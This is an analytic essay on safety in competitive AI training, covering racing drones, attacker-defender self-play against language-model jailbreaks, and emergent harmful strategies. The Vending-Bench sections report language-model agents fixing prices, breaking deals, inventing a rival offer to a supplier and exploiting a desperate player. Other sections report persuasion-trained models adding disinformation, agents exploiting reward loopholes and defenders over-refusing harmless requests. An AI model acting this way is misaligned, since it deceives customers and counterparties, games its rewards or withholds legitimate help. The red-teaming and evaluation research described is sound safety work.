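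Imagine a match against the old rival and a match against the new one, played side by side with the same luck. Until the two rivals choose different actions, the matches are identical and so are their costs. The chance that they first differ at step t is at most ε. From then on the matches may have nothing in common, and the remaining cost can change by at most c_max/(1 − γ), where c_max is the highest cost of a single step. Discounting this back to the start and adding up the steps gives

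|J′ − J| ≤ Σₜ γᵗ · ε · c_max/(1 − γ) = ε·c_max/(1 − γ)²

With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, the bound is 100. That is also the largest possible discounted cost, so the test result does not narrow the range of possible costs. The sum somewhat overstates the possible change because the matches can separate for the first time only once. Accounting for this lowers the bound to about 50. Some games reach that figure, such as one in which a rare move by the rival leaves the agent in a state with a cost of 1 at every later step. Keeping the possible change below 1 requires that the rival alter no more than about one action in 10,000.

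The same reasoning applies to a crash that ends the match. At 50 decisions per second, a 16-second race has 800 steps. A rival that acts differently in 1% of those steps will do so at least once in 99.97% of races, so in the worst case the crash probability can rise from almost 0 to almost 1.

In practice, most changes in an opponent's actions are harmless, and an opponent that changes for unrelated reasons will seldom choose the few harmful ones. But an opponent that gains from the agent's violations has an incentive to learn exactly those actions. Because there is so little theory about changed opponents, evidence has to come from experiments that vary them.

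### League training for racing drones

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with quadrotors. The 220-gram drones fly three laps of a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates, at up to 22 metres per second. The agents learn in simulation, which includes a rough model of the downward airflow that disturbs a drone flying below another. The measure of safety is race completion, the average share of the race that a drone covers before it crashes or finishes.

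They compared five ways of training, all with the same basic learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO):

- Single-agent training, in which the drone flies alone and never observes an opponent.
- Independent PPO, in which four agents learn at the same time in shared races.
- Fictitious self-play, in which the agent races against saved copies of itself from earlier in training.
- League training, which adds a fixed pool of other agents to those past copies.
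- League training without the attention encoder, a part of the network that processes any number of opponents in any order.

In the league, the learner faces past copies of itself 75% of the time. The training program saves a copy every 100 iterations, about 55 in all. It picks recent copies more often but still uses old ones, so that the agent does not forget how to deal with weaker play. The rest of the time, opponents come from a pool of 20 fixed policies. Four are single-agent racers, which fly fast and ignore everyone else. The other 16 come from different stages of training of four independent PPO agents. Training takes about 200 million steps, or 27 hours on one graphics card, not counting the time to train the pool.

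To compare the methods, Geles and colleagues took four policies from each and drew 1,000 four-drone line-ups from the combined set. They raced each line-up 64 times in simulation. They also raced four copies of each policy against each other. The table gives lap times from the mixed races and results from the races between copies.

| Training | Opponents in training | Average lap | Four copies of one policy |
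|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | None | 4.93 s | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Independent PPO | Three other learners | 5.02 s | About 60% race completion |
| Fictitious self-play | Past copies | 5.06 s | About 90% race completion |
| League | Past copies and a pool of 20 | 4.96 s | About 90% race completion |

In the mixed races, league training had the highest completion rate, while fictitious self-play reached about 80%. Most crashes were collisions with opponents, except in the version without the attention encoder, which hit gates more often than it hit opponents. Adding opponents to training is therefore not enough if the network processes information about them poorly.

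The independent PPO agents are the clearest example of how non-stationarity can hide safety problems. The four agents almost never collide when they race the partners they trained with, because each has settled on a different line around the track. A test among those four would make them look very safe, but against copies of themselves they complete only about 60% of the race. Their opponents did keep changing during training, but the four changed together and settled on a shared convention that unfamiliar opponents do not follow.

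Geles and colleagues also varied the number of copies from one to eight, in races separate from the 64,000 mixed races. Averaged over these field sizes, league-trained drones crashed in 23.30% of cases and single-agent drones in 77.99%. The gap is large partly because single-agent drones cannot see their opponents. Fictitious self-play is a fairer comparison, and it does about as well as the league with four copies, the number the league trained with. The league does better with more drones, although its race completion also falls, to 56% with eight.

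The mixed races also favour the league because the test set includes single-agent and independent PPO racers, which the league-trained agents had met in training and those trained by fictitious self-play had not. Only races against held-out opponents, which no method has trained against, would show how much of the league's advantage carries over to unfamiliar rivals. Still, the result fits a broader pattern, since the choice of training opponents also mattered for GT Sophy, an agent that races cars in the video game Gran Turismo.

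Single-agent policies won the largest share of the mixed races, even though they failed to finish most of them. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that these reckless policies may be the better choice if only first place counts.

### The races against a human champion

The league-trained policy then flew real drones, without further training, against Marvin Schaepper, five-time Swiss national drone racing champion. In five one-on-one races, the policy always finished, while Schaepper completed 53.33% of the race on average. In four races between Schaepper and three autonomous drones, the autonomous drones completed 91.67% on average and Schaepper 58.33%. He finished ahead of an autonomous drone only once, when two of them collided and left him in second place. In one of the one-on-one races, his drone and the autonomous drone made contact in mid-air.

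Flying alone, Schaepper completed all ten of his time trials, so something about racing made him crash more. Geles and colleagues attribute this to competitive pressure. They say he usually fell behind and took more risks to catch up, whereas the policy kept the same safety margins whether it was leading or trailing. Schaepper likewise said that falling behind at the start often forces a pilot into riskier lines. The claim about the policy is harder to judge from these races, because the autonomous drones were nearly always ahead of him.

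The two sides also had very different information. A system of 42 cameras measured the position and velocity of every drone up to 400 times per second, and the policy received these measurements for its own drone and all its rivals. Schaepper had the standard first-person video, so he could not see a drone behind him, and he reported that tightly packed groups made it hard to plan overtaking. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this handicap from the effect of pressure.

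Nine races with one pilot on one track are also a small sample. Five finishes out of five do not rule out a high crash rate, since a policy that crashed in 45% of its races would still finish five in a row about 5% of the time.

### Did the drones learn safety without being told?

Geles and colleagues write that their policies learn safe behaviour "without explicit safety constraints". This is true in that they use no cost limit or safety filter, but their reward function penalises danger directly.

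When the nearest opponent's distance d falls below 0.2 metres, the drone loses at each step

(0.01·v + 1) · exp(−7(d − 0.1)/0.1)

where v is its speed in metres per second and 0.1 metres is the distance at which the simulator counts a collision. At 15 metres per second, close to the average racing speed, this penalty is about 1.15 at the point of contact and 0.035 at 0.15 metres. For comparison, the drone earns about 0.3 per step for progress along the track. A collision with another drone brings a further penalty of about 1.15 at that speed and, nine times out of ten, ends the race for the drone.

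Being out of the race is by far the largest of these losses. With the discount factor of 0.985, a drone that crashes loses future progress worth about 0.3/0.015 = 20. So a drone rewarded only for its own speed already has a strong incentive to avoid collisions once it can see its opponents.

The reward for beating others is much smaller. In a field of four, each place gained is worth 0.0025 per step, or about 0.17 over the rest of a long race, which is less than a hundredth of the reward an agent loses by crashing. These agents therefore have almost no incentive to risk a collision to push a rival out. The experiment is good evidence that varied opponents teach a drone to fly safely among others that are also trying to avoid crashes, but it provides little evidence about contests in which one side can benefit from the other's crash.

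The designers also tuned the coefficient that multiplies speed in the penalties. In races between four copies of an agent, raising it made the drones slower and safer. The designers chose 0.01, at which the drones completed just over 89% of the race. But the agents trained by league and by fictitious self-play differ mainly in the opponents they faced, so the league's better results in crowded races probably come from its opponents.

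### Language models as attacker and defender

Research on language model safety does study opponents that profit from violations. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusal. Training on a fixed collection of jailbreaks prepares a model only for attacks that are already known. Since 2025, several groups have trained an attacker together with the defender, so that the attacks change as the defence improves.

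*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make it harder to handle, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate classifier judges whether the request and the answer are harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The attacker wins if it obtains a harmful answer or gets the defender to refuse a harmless request. The method includes harmless requests because the defender could otherwise win by refusing everything.

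They also prove that, in an idealised version of the game, the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium. In this version, the defender receives −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, and the attacker receives the opposite. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender answers some prompt unsafely at equilibrium. An attacker who always sends that prompt would give the defender −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But then the defender could gain by refusing everything, which earns at least 0, so this was not an equilibrium.

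The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- "Safe" means safe according to the judge, so an error in the judge is an error in the guarantee.
- Training has to reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say plainly that the theorem does not promise this, and the payoff xy shows how two learners can circle an equilibrium for ever.
- The defender must be free to refuse everything. To account for additional terms in the training reward, Liu and colleagues reinterpret the game as one in which the defender may not refuse harmless requests. Refusing everything is then no longer permitted, although they say the guarantee still applies unchanged. The proof would need another fallback, such as a defender that refuses only harmful requests, and that defender would have to recognise them.
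- The defender's answer to each prompt must be fixed. Real models sample their answers at random. If a model answers some prompt harmfully half the time (−1) and perfectly half the time (+1), the average is 0, and a Nash equilibrium can include this behaviour for prompts that the attacker never sends.

*MAGIC* (2026) closes this last gap by using a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's answer must be optimal for every possible prompt, including those the attacker doesn't send. The guarantee is stronger, but the equilibrium is harder to reach because the defender gets no practice on prompts that never come up in training.

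In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) disagree with two parts of this design. They argue that the game should not be zero-sum, because an attacker that wins whenever the defender fails can win by making it produce gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. They also train two separate models, because they consider a model able to write harmful attacks necessarily unsafe as a defender.

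### How much does a learning attacker add?

Both groups compared their method with a version in which the attacker does not improve. For this baseline, Liu and colleagues trained the defender on a fixed set of attacks, while Paulus and colleagues used an attacker that learns the required format but does not get better at jailbreaking. The table shows the share of attacks that succeed on three standard benchmarks. The studies used different models and judges, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

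| Study | Benchmark | Before training | Attacker does not improve | Attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| | HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| | DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Paulus and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| | HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| | DAN | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

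Training against a learning attacker helps in five of the six rows. The gain is clear on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training prompts in both studies, but small on HarmBench. In most rows, more than half of the improvement over the original model comes from training against an attacker that does not improve.

Averaging model weights mattered more to AdvGame than having an attacker that learns. During training, Paulus and colleagues generate attacks and answers with a moving average of each model's recent weights. Without this averaging, attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 49.5% of the time instead of 8.5%. The researchers suggest that the models otherwise overfit to each other's latest changes. This is consistent with the theory for the payoff xy, where the average behaves better than the individual steps, although averaging weights is not the same as averaging policies.

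The results also depend on how attack success is judged. Liu and colleagues report that their training reduced the success of DAN attacks on a model with 7 billion parameters from 39.0% to 22.2%. When Paulus and colleagues tested the released model with a different judge, which assessed harm instead of refusal, they found a success rate of 36.3% both before and after training. With AdvGame, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the defender answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on one of the two models, so part of the added safety came from refusing too much.

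Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, return to a single model with a zero-sum reward and add a memory of past failures for the model to practise on again. PAIR, a common automated attack, then succeeded 2.4% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 80.4% for the undefended model and 3.1% for the best competing defence. On another model, Vicuna-7B, their method was the best on only three of six attacks. Sharing one model between the attacker and defender is also awkward because their rewards always add up to 1, so with equal weights the sum is the same whatever the model does. The model can learn only if the algorithm uses each role's own reward to update the model on that role's text.

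### Forgetting old attacks

Wang and colleagues added the memory because a defender that follows a moving attacker may lose its resistance to attacks it has already learned to refuse. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, turn this into a measurement. They take the attacks that worked at an earlier time t₀, replay them against the defender at a later time t, and calculate

F(t₀, t) = average of (success rate at t − success rate at t₀)

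A positive value means that the defender has become more vulnerable to old attacks. The attacker can also get worse, by settling on a few tricks that have earned it high rewards. Yu and colleagues tested the attacker from *MAGIC* on four models it had not trained against. After 300 training steps, it succeeded 14.33% of the time, compared with 33.46% for an attacker with no such training. It did worse even against the defender from *MAGIC*, succeeding 3.83% of the time compared with 10.50% for the other attacker.

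Their remedy resembles the drone league. The attacker earns a bonus for using rare combinations of topic and style, and the defender keeps practising on an archive of past attacks. The archive gives more weight to attacks that still look dangerous and gradually less to old evidence, because the defender has since changed. With these additions, the attacker succeeded 67.71% of the time against the same four models. When Yu and colleagues set later defenders against attackers from earlier rounds, no attacker succeeded more than 1.88% of the time.

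All of this training used single-message attacks. Yu and colleagues also tested their defender against an automated attacker that spreads each harmful request over several messages and tries ten strategies per request. At least one strategy worked for 79.1% of the requests, compared with 94.9% before training.

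## What harmful strategies has competition produced?

Unlike the attackers in the language-model experiments, which were trained to cause harm, the agents in the cases below were asked only to win, make a profit or get votes. Some did so in ways that hurt a rival, a customer or an audience. Some of these agents learned the harmful behavior in competitive training, so competition may have caused it. Others were already trained and showed it only when entered in a contest, which is weaker evidence about the effects of competition.

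### Opponents knocked to the ground

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of simulated agents with four-legged "ant" or humanoid bodies against each other in four games. In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face, each with its goal behind the other. The first to reach its goal gets +1,000 and the other gets −1,000. If neither arrives, both get −1,000.

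This win-or-lose reward has no term for contact, but the ants learned to block their opponents and topple them with their legs. The humanoids had the same reward but mostly tried to avoid each other, with an occasional hard bump.

In Sumo, knocking the other agent down or out of the ring is the aim of the game, and the humanoids learned to do it with their heads. The scoring also encouraged recklessness, because a draw cost both agents 1,000 points, as much as a defeat. An agent that attacks and wins with probability p, and otherwise loses, expects

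1000p − 1000(1 − p) = 2000p − 1000

An agent that avoids contact and draws gets −1,000, so attacking is better whenever p is above zero, even if the attacker will probably be thrown. If a draw were worth 0, attacking would be better only when p was above one half.

The designers penalized impacts, but the penalty was tiny and was absent for most of the training. It was part of a reward that they added at every step to help the agents learn to stand and walk, and faded out over the first 500 rounds of training (1,000 in a penalty shoot-out game). For the humanoid, this reward gave 5 points for staying upright and subtracted 0.0000005 times the squared contact force. Each component of the force was capped at 1, so each could subtract at most half a millionth of a point.

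Bansal and colleagues measured each win rate over 800 games and described the behaviour from videos. They did not count falls or record how hard the agents hit each other, so we know that toppling emerged but not how often. Training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced somewhat different behaviour. In another Sumo run, one agent learned to charge while its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. A designer who looks at only one run may therefore miss a harmful strategy that the same reward produces in another.

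A limit on contact force, set in advance, would have caught the toppling in Run to Goal. Sumo is harder because the aim is to knock the opponent over, so the designers would have to specify which ways of doing so are acceptable. A rule against deception would be even harder to write because feints are an ordinary part of football. In the shoot-out, the kicker learned to fool the defender by moving quickly left and right near the ball.

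### Loopholes in the rules and the simulator

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) uses a game of hide-and-seek in which nobody gets hurt. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers play among walls, boxes and ramps. Agents can move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. At each step, every hider gets +1 if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps, and the first 40% are unscored preparation time during which the seekers cannot move.

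The agents learned by self-play, and each new strategy put pressure on the other side to find an answer:

| Side | Strategy | Appeared after about |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Run away and chase | The start of training |
| Hiders | Build a shelter from locked boxes | 25 million games |
| Seekers | Climb into the shelter over a ramp | 100 million games |
| Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | 110 million games |
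| Seekers | Stand on a box and "surf" it to the shelter | 380 million games |
| Hiders | Lock every box before building | Later still |

Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent move by applying a force to itself, even when it is not touching the ground. If the agent stands on a box and grips it, the box moves with it. Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage.

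A safety check after 110 million games would thus have missed the most surprising strategy in the experiment. A check on a smaller training run would have missed more, because runs with a quarter or less of the usual batch of data per update never reached the stage where ramps were locked. The scores also gave little warning, since the hiders' reward kept falling after they had discovered how to stop box surfing. This was probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues followed the stages by tracking how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. They warn that such statistics can also be ambiguous and take a lot of work to design for larger environments.

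Agents that strayed too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square, received a penalty of −10, ten times the most they could earn in a step. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, explains that without such a penalty, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. The same list includes hiders that exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, which the penalty doesn't forbid because it applies only to agents. Seekers also learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves into the air.

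OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. This is a safety concern because a simulator also computes the safety cost. An agent that can exploit an error in how boxes move can also exploit an error in how the simulator detects collisions. The designers of the racing agent GT Sophy encountered loopholes in its penalties. A rule against box surfing would have been easy to write, but only for someone who already knew it was possible.

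### Customers who pay more

The harm can also fall on people outside the competition. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let algorithms set prices in a simulated market where a few sellers compete repeatedly. The algorithms used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. They consistently learned to charge buyers more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate with one another.

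The high prices depended on a pattern of punishment. If a seller cut its price, the strategies led to a period of low prices, followed by a gradual return to the high ones. To see why this works, suppose two kiosks each earn 10 a day at the high price. A kiosk that undercuts the other earns 16 that day. In a price war, each earns 5. If a kiosk values tomorrow's income at 95% of today's, undercutting gains 6 now and loses 5 on each day of the war that follows:

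- A one-day war costs 5 × 0.95 = 4.75, so undercutting still pays.
- A two-day war costs 4.75 + 4.51 = 9.26, so it does not.

A short war is therefore enough of a threat, and a return to high prices afterwards spares the punisher a permanent loss.

The pattern also helps distinguish collusion from a failure to learn. Two algorithms might charge high prices only because they have not yet learned that a lower price would sell more. A tester can check by manually lowering one seller's price for a single period. Colluding sellers will start a price war and then return to high prices, while sellers that have merely failed to learn will not respond in any particular way.

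Constraints that only protect the competitors from each other would not catch this conduct, because both sellers earn more from it. The customers are not players, so they have no cost function unless the designer adds one. A ban on agreeing prices doesn't help if it is enforced by checking for messages between the sellers, because they send none. A price cap would work, but whoever sets it needs to know the competitive price, which changes with costs and demand. A designer could also prevent the algorithm from using rivals' past prices. That would remove the punishment, but it would also stop a seller from responding to a rival that had lowered its price for legitimate reasons.

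### Does the collusion depend on the algorithm?

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* argues that the danger is often overstated. It studies algorithms that learn from their own past results which price is most profitable. A large class of these are mean-based, which roughly means that they seldom pick a price whose average past profit is clearly worse than another's. The paper proves that mean-based algorithms reliably reach the Nash equilibrium in Bertrand competition, the standard model of sellers who compete on price. In simulations, most other learning algorithms also reached it. Prices stayed high only when all sellers ran the same symmetric version of certain algorithms, and the effect disappeared as the number of sellers grew.

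Two sellers could keep prices high by running identical copies of an algorithm that has no randomness, starting from the same point. They will always choose the same price on the same day, so neither ever sees what happens when it undercuts the other, and the high price looks best to both. This doesn't require either seller to punish undercutting, and a small difference between the copies could break the pattern.

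Calvano and colleagues report a more robust result, which held across differences in the sellers' costs and demand, changes in the number of sellers, and several kinds of uncertainty. The two findings can both be true because the algorithms differ. To punish a rival, a seller must react to what the rival did before, and an algorithm that only averages its own profits for each price cannot do that deliberately. It is still an open question which kind of algorithm real sellers use, and neither simulation can show this.

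Another objection is that Q-learning has to try its prices many times before a pattern settles, which is practical in a simulation but expensive for a real shop. Language models may not need this trial and error, because their training data includes descriptions of cartels and they can exchange messages.

### Language models with vending machines

The start-up Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a language model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. It starts with $500, and according to TechFeed, only the bank balance at the end counts. The model has instructions to do whatever it takes to raise that balance. The main score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

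In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, each model runs its own machine at the same location, and the models can email each other, trade goods and send money. The July 2026 round included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They knew that their rivals were AI systems, but pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

All three sellers paid $1.50 per bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller on the street.

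This episode is relevant to both objections about pricing algorithms. The sellers came from three different companies, so their algorithms were not matched, and they reached a price floor without a long period of trial and error. But they discussed the floor by email, so this was an ordinary cartel, and a short-lived one, rather than the silent kind that Calvano and colleagues found. The episode does not show that language models can keep prices high without communicating with each other.

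A rule against agreeing on prices would have caught the proposal, since it was in writing. A rule that agents must keep their promises would have hurt customers by holding Sol to the cartel price. Reports that list collusion and broken deals together therefore mix harm to customers with harm to fellow conspirators.

Newspaper accounts also disagree about who won. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechFeed reports that figure as Opus 5's average over five runs of the single-player test. It puts Sol first in the Arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechFeed's account is more plausible because Andon Labs scores the single-player test by averaging five runs.

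### Was it the competition?

Andon Labs called Claude Opus 4.6 "highly motivated to win", as quoted by Inc., and reported that it colluded on prices, deceived other players, exploited a player in a desperate situation, and lied to suppliers and customers. Futurism also reported that the model formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly, but that Opus 4.8 engaged only in price fixing, and did so less often.

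The trend reversed with the next model, Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, when the model met Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, neither rival started any price-fixing, but Fable 5 did. It also planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate that competitor's prices, and it told a supplier about a cheaper rival offer that did not exist. In Andon Labs' other, internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 43% and 95%.

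The models' weights stayed fixed while they competed at running vending machines in the Arena, so their conduct came from their earlier training, their instructions and the situation. Competition alone cannot explain this conduct, because models in the same game behaved differently. A model could also lie to a supplier or withhold a refund without having a rival. Measuring the effect of competition would require running the same model with and without competitors, under the same instructions, and counting the same offences in both.

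It is also unclear whether misconduct increases earnings. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but its honesty may not be the reason. Andon Labs found that, at its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory more than twice as often. GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena than Opus 4.7 while quoting truthful prices to suppliers and paying all its refunds, although it joined price cartels.

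### Audiences that are misled

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win. They used two open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, with about 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each of these three tasks had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

For each source text, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, then each chose the message they preferred. In the simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to reproduce the message the majority chose, along with the reasoning that led to it. In the other method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

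The trained models then competed with the untrained ones for the audience's choice and took between 50.1% and 57.5% of the wins. For the sales task, El and Zou also asked real people, who preferred the pitch from the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. So the training made the messages more appealing, at least in that case.

GPT-4o checked each message for harm by answering the same question about it. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged.

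| What GPT-4o looked for | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
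| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

The flagged share rose in nine of the ten rows. El and Zou describe this as a bargain in which the models trade alignment for success. In the abstract, they report relative changes, such as a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% increase in sales.

The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, from 2.28% to 2.60% for Llama trained with text feedback, amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. When GPT-4o judged the untrained model's pitches three times, its results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider gap than the one the training produced. The 6.3% gain comes from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract similarly pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

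The clearest result is in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49 while the model's share of wins grew by 7.5 points. In one example, the source article said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote 80. Other results don't fit a trade-off between honesty and winning. On the same task, Llama became more popular while its disinformation fell. In Qwen's sales pitches, rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation by more than half but increased the share of wins by less than a tenth of a point.

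El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. The models again became more successful. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but disinformation in speeches did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. El and Zou therefore treat the increases in misrepresentation and populist language as robust and the other effects as dependent on the audience.

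GPT-4o also used a narrow definition of disinformation. It checked only whether the message contained a number that the source did not, so it would flag a true statistic from outside the source but miss a false claim without a number. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 examples for four of the questions and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement, but they used the same definitions.

The experiment does not establish whether competition caused the change. The two messages in each training comparison came from the same model, so no rival adapted or responded. The training rewarded whatever a reader preferred, and the same method could train a single seller with no competitors. El and Zou also did not fine-tune a control model without the audience's preferences. Training one on randomly picked messages would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself, which matters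 most for results like Qwen's sales pitches.

The study set a constraint in advance by prompting the models to stay true to the product description, the biography or the facts of the article. The flagged messages violated this instruction, and nothing in the experiment enforced it. The simulated audience judged the messages without the source text, and if a message won with an invented detail, the model was trained to write more like it. A simple program that checked whether every number in a post also appeared in the article would have caught the false death toll, but not the pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. El and Zou suggest running such checks during training, though they expect that no set of individual checks will cover every kind of misconduct.

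## Can penalties teach an agent to compete fairly?

An obvious way to stop an agent from ramming its rivals is to reduce its reward whenever it hits one. Engineers at Sony AI tried this with GT Sophy, which learned to race in the video game Gran Turismo Sport. Sony AI describes how it chose the penalties in *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022). *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports the agent's races against four of the world's best human players.

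GT Sophy earned reward for progress around the track and lost reward for leaving the track or hitting a wall. With these rewards alone, it learned to follow a fast opponent rather than race it, because following earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. The designers added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars, which gave the agent a reason to drive close to them. Its behavior near other cars then depended largely on the size of the collision penalty.

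### Too timid, then too rough

In early tests against strong players at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, the designers penalized the agent for every collision. It braked when others passed and gave way when they approached. To see the effect more clearly, they trained another agent with very large penalties. It pulled to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to go by and then drove alone.

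A large penalty can outweigh the reward for passing. If passing a car is worth 10 points and one attempt in ten ends in contact, an agent with a penalty of 50 loses an average of 5 points per attempt to contact, so passing is still worthwhile. With a penalty of 200, it loses 20 and does better by staying away. The agent also loses points when a rival drives into it, so being near a careless opponent is risky even if the agent drives flawlessly. Sony AI worried that human players would notice this and bully the agent off the road.

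The designers then tried to penalize only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to predict who was to blame but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules by hand, based on conversations with stewards, the referees who judge incidents in these races. Every version left some collisions unpenalized, and the agent learned to exploit these gaps. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. Just over a week before the first public event in July 2021, the agents were shoving cars out of the way and blocking hard. The developer's players warned that the organizers would throw the agents out.

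A fault rule can be less accurate in training than it is on collisions between human drivers. Suppose a rule assigns blame correctly in 95 of every 100 human collisions. An agent trained with that rule will have a different mix of collisions, because it will drift towards the kinds that the rule wrongly blames on others and that therefore carry no penalty.

### A small price for any contact

In the last week before the event, the designers changed the reward again. It now had up to three collision penalties, which added together:

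- The any-collision penalty applied whenever the agent touched another car, whoever was at fault. It was small.
- The rear-end penalty applied when the agent ran into the car in front. It grew with the square of the difference in speed, so hitting a car twice as fast cost four times as much.
- The unsporting-collision penalty applied when the agent rear-ended a car, sideswiped one on a straight or collided in the middle of a turn. The designers used it only on the very fast Circuit de la Sarthe.

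The any-collision penalty closed the loopholes by penalizing every contact. It could stay small because the other two penalties covered the clearer cases.

The timidity did not return, and Sony AI credits this to better driving and better training opponents. In the example above, if only one attempt in fifty ends in contact, even a penalty of 200 averages just 4 points per attempt, so passing is worthwhile again. A penalty that ignores fault therefore discourages passing less as the agent becomes more skilful. A fault rule may instead work less well as skill grows, because a more skilful agent is also better at finding loopholes. This seems to me the main reason to prefer a penalty that ignores fault.

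Part of the added skill came from better information about other cars. An early version gave the agent only the distance to the nearest car along a set of rays, which did not show directly whether that car was braking. The final version gave the agent the positions, velocities and accelerations of the cars ahead and behind.

Four copies of GT Sophy lost the July event to the four human drivers, 86 points to 70. The agents received two collision infractions and one warning, and the humans received one infraction. The event does not show how much the new penalties helped, because in the same week the designers also changed other training settings and picked the best agents from a new batch. After more changes, including a larger network, GT Sophy won the October rematch 104–52. At Sarthe, the race with the most incidents, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received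 one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to show whether the agents or the humans drove more cleanly.

A controlled comparison provides better evidence. Wurman and colleagues trained some agents without the any-collision penalty and others with no collision penalties at all. Each then drove ten seven-lap team races at Sarthe against copies of the October agent. Agents trained with fewer penalties were more aggressive, as measured by "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that might earn a penalty. Stewards and test drivers judged both altered versions much too unsportsmanlike.

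### What the training opponents taught

The designers ran a similar comparison of training opponents. They trained five agents from scratch against each of three populations and raced them in teams of four against the October agent at Sarthe. A team score of 19.5 out of 39 was a tie.

| Training opponents | Result against the October agent |
|---|---|
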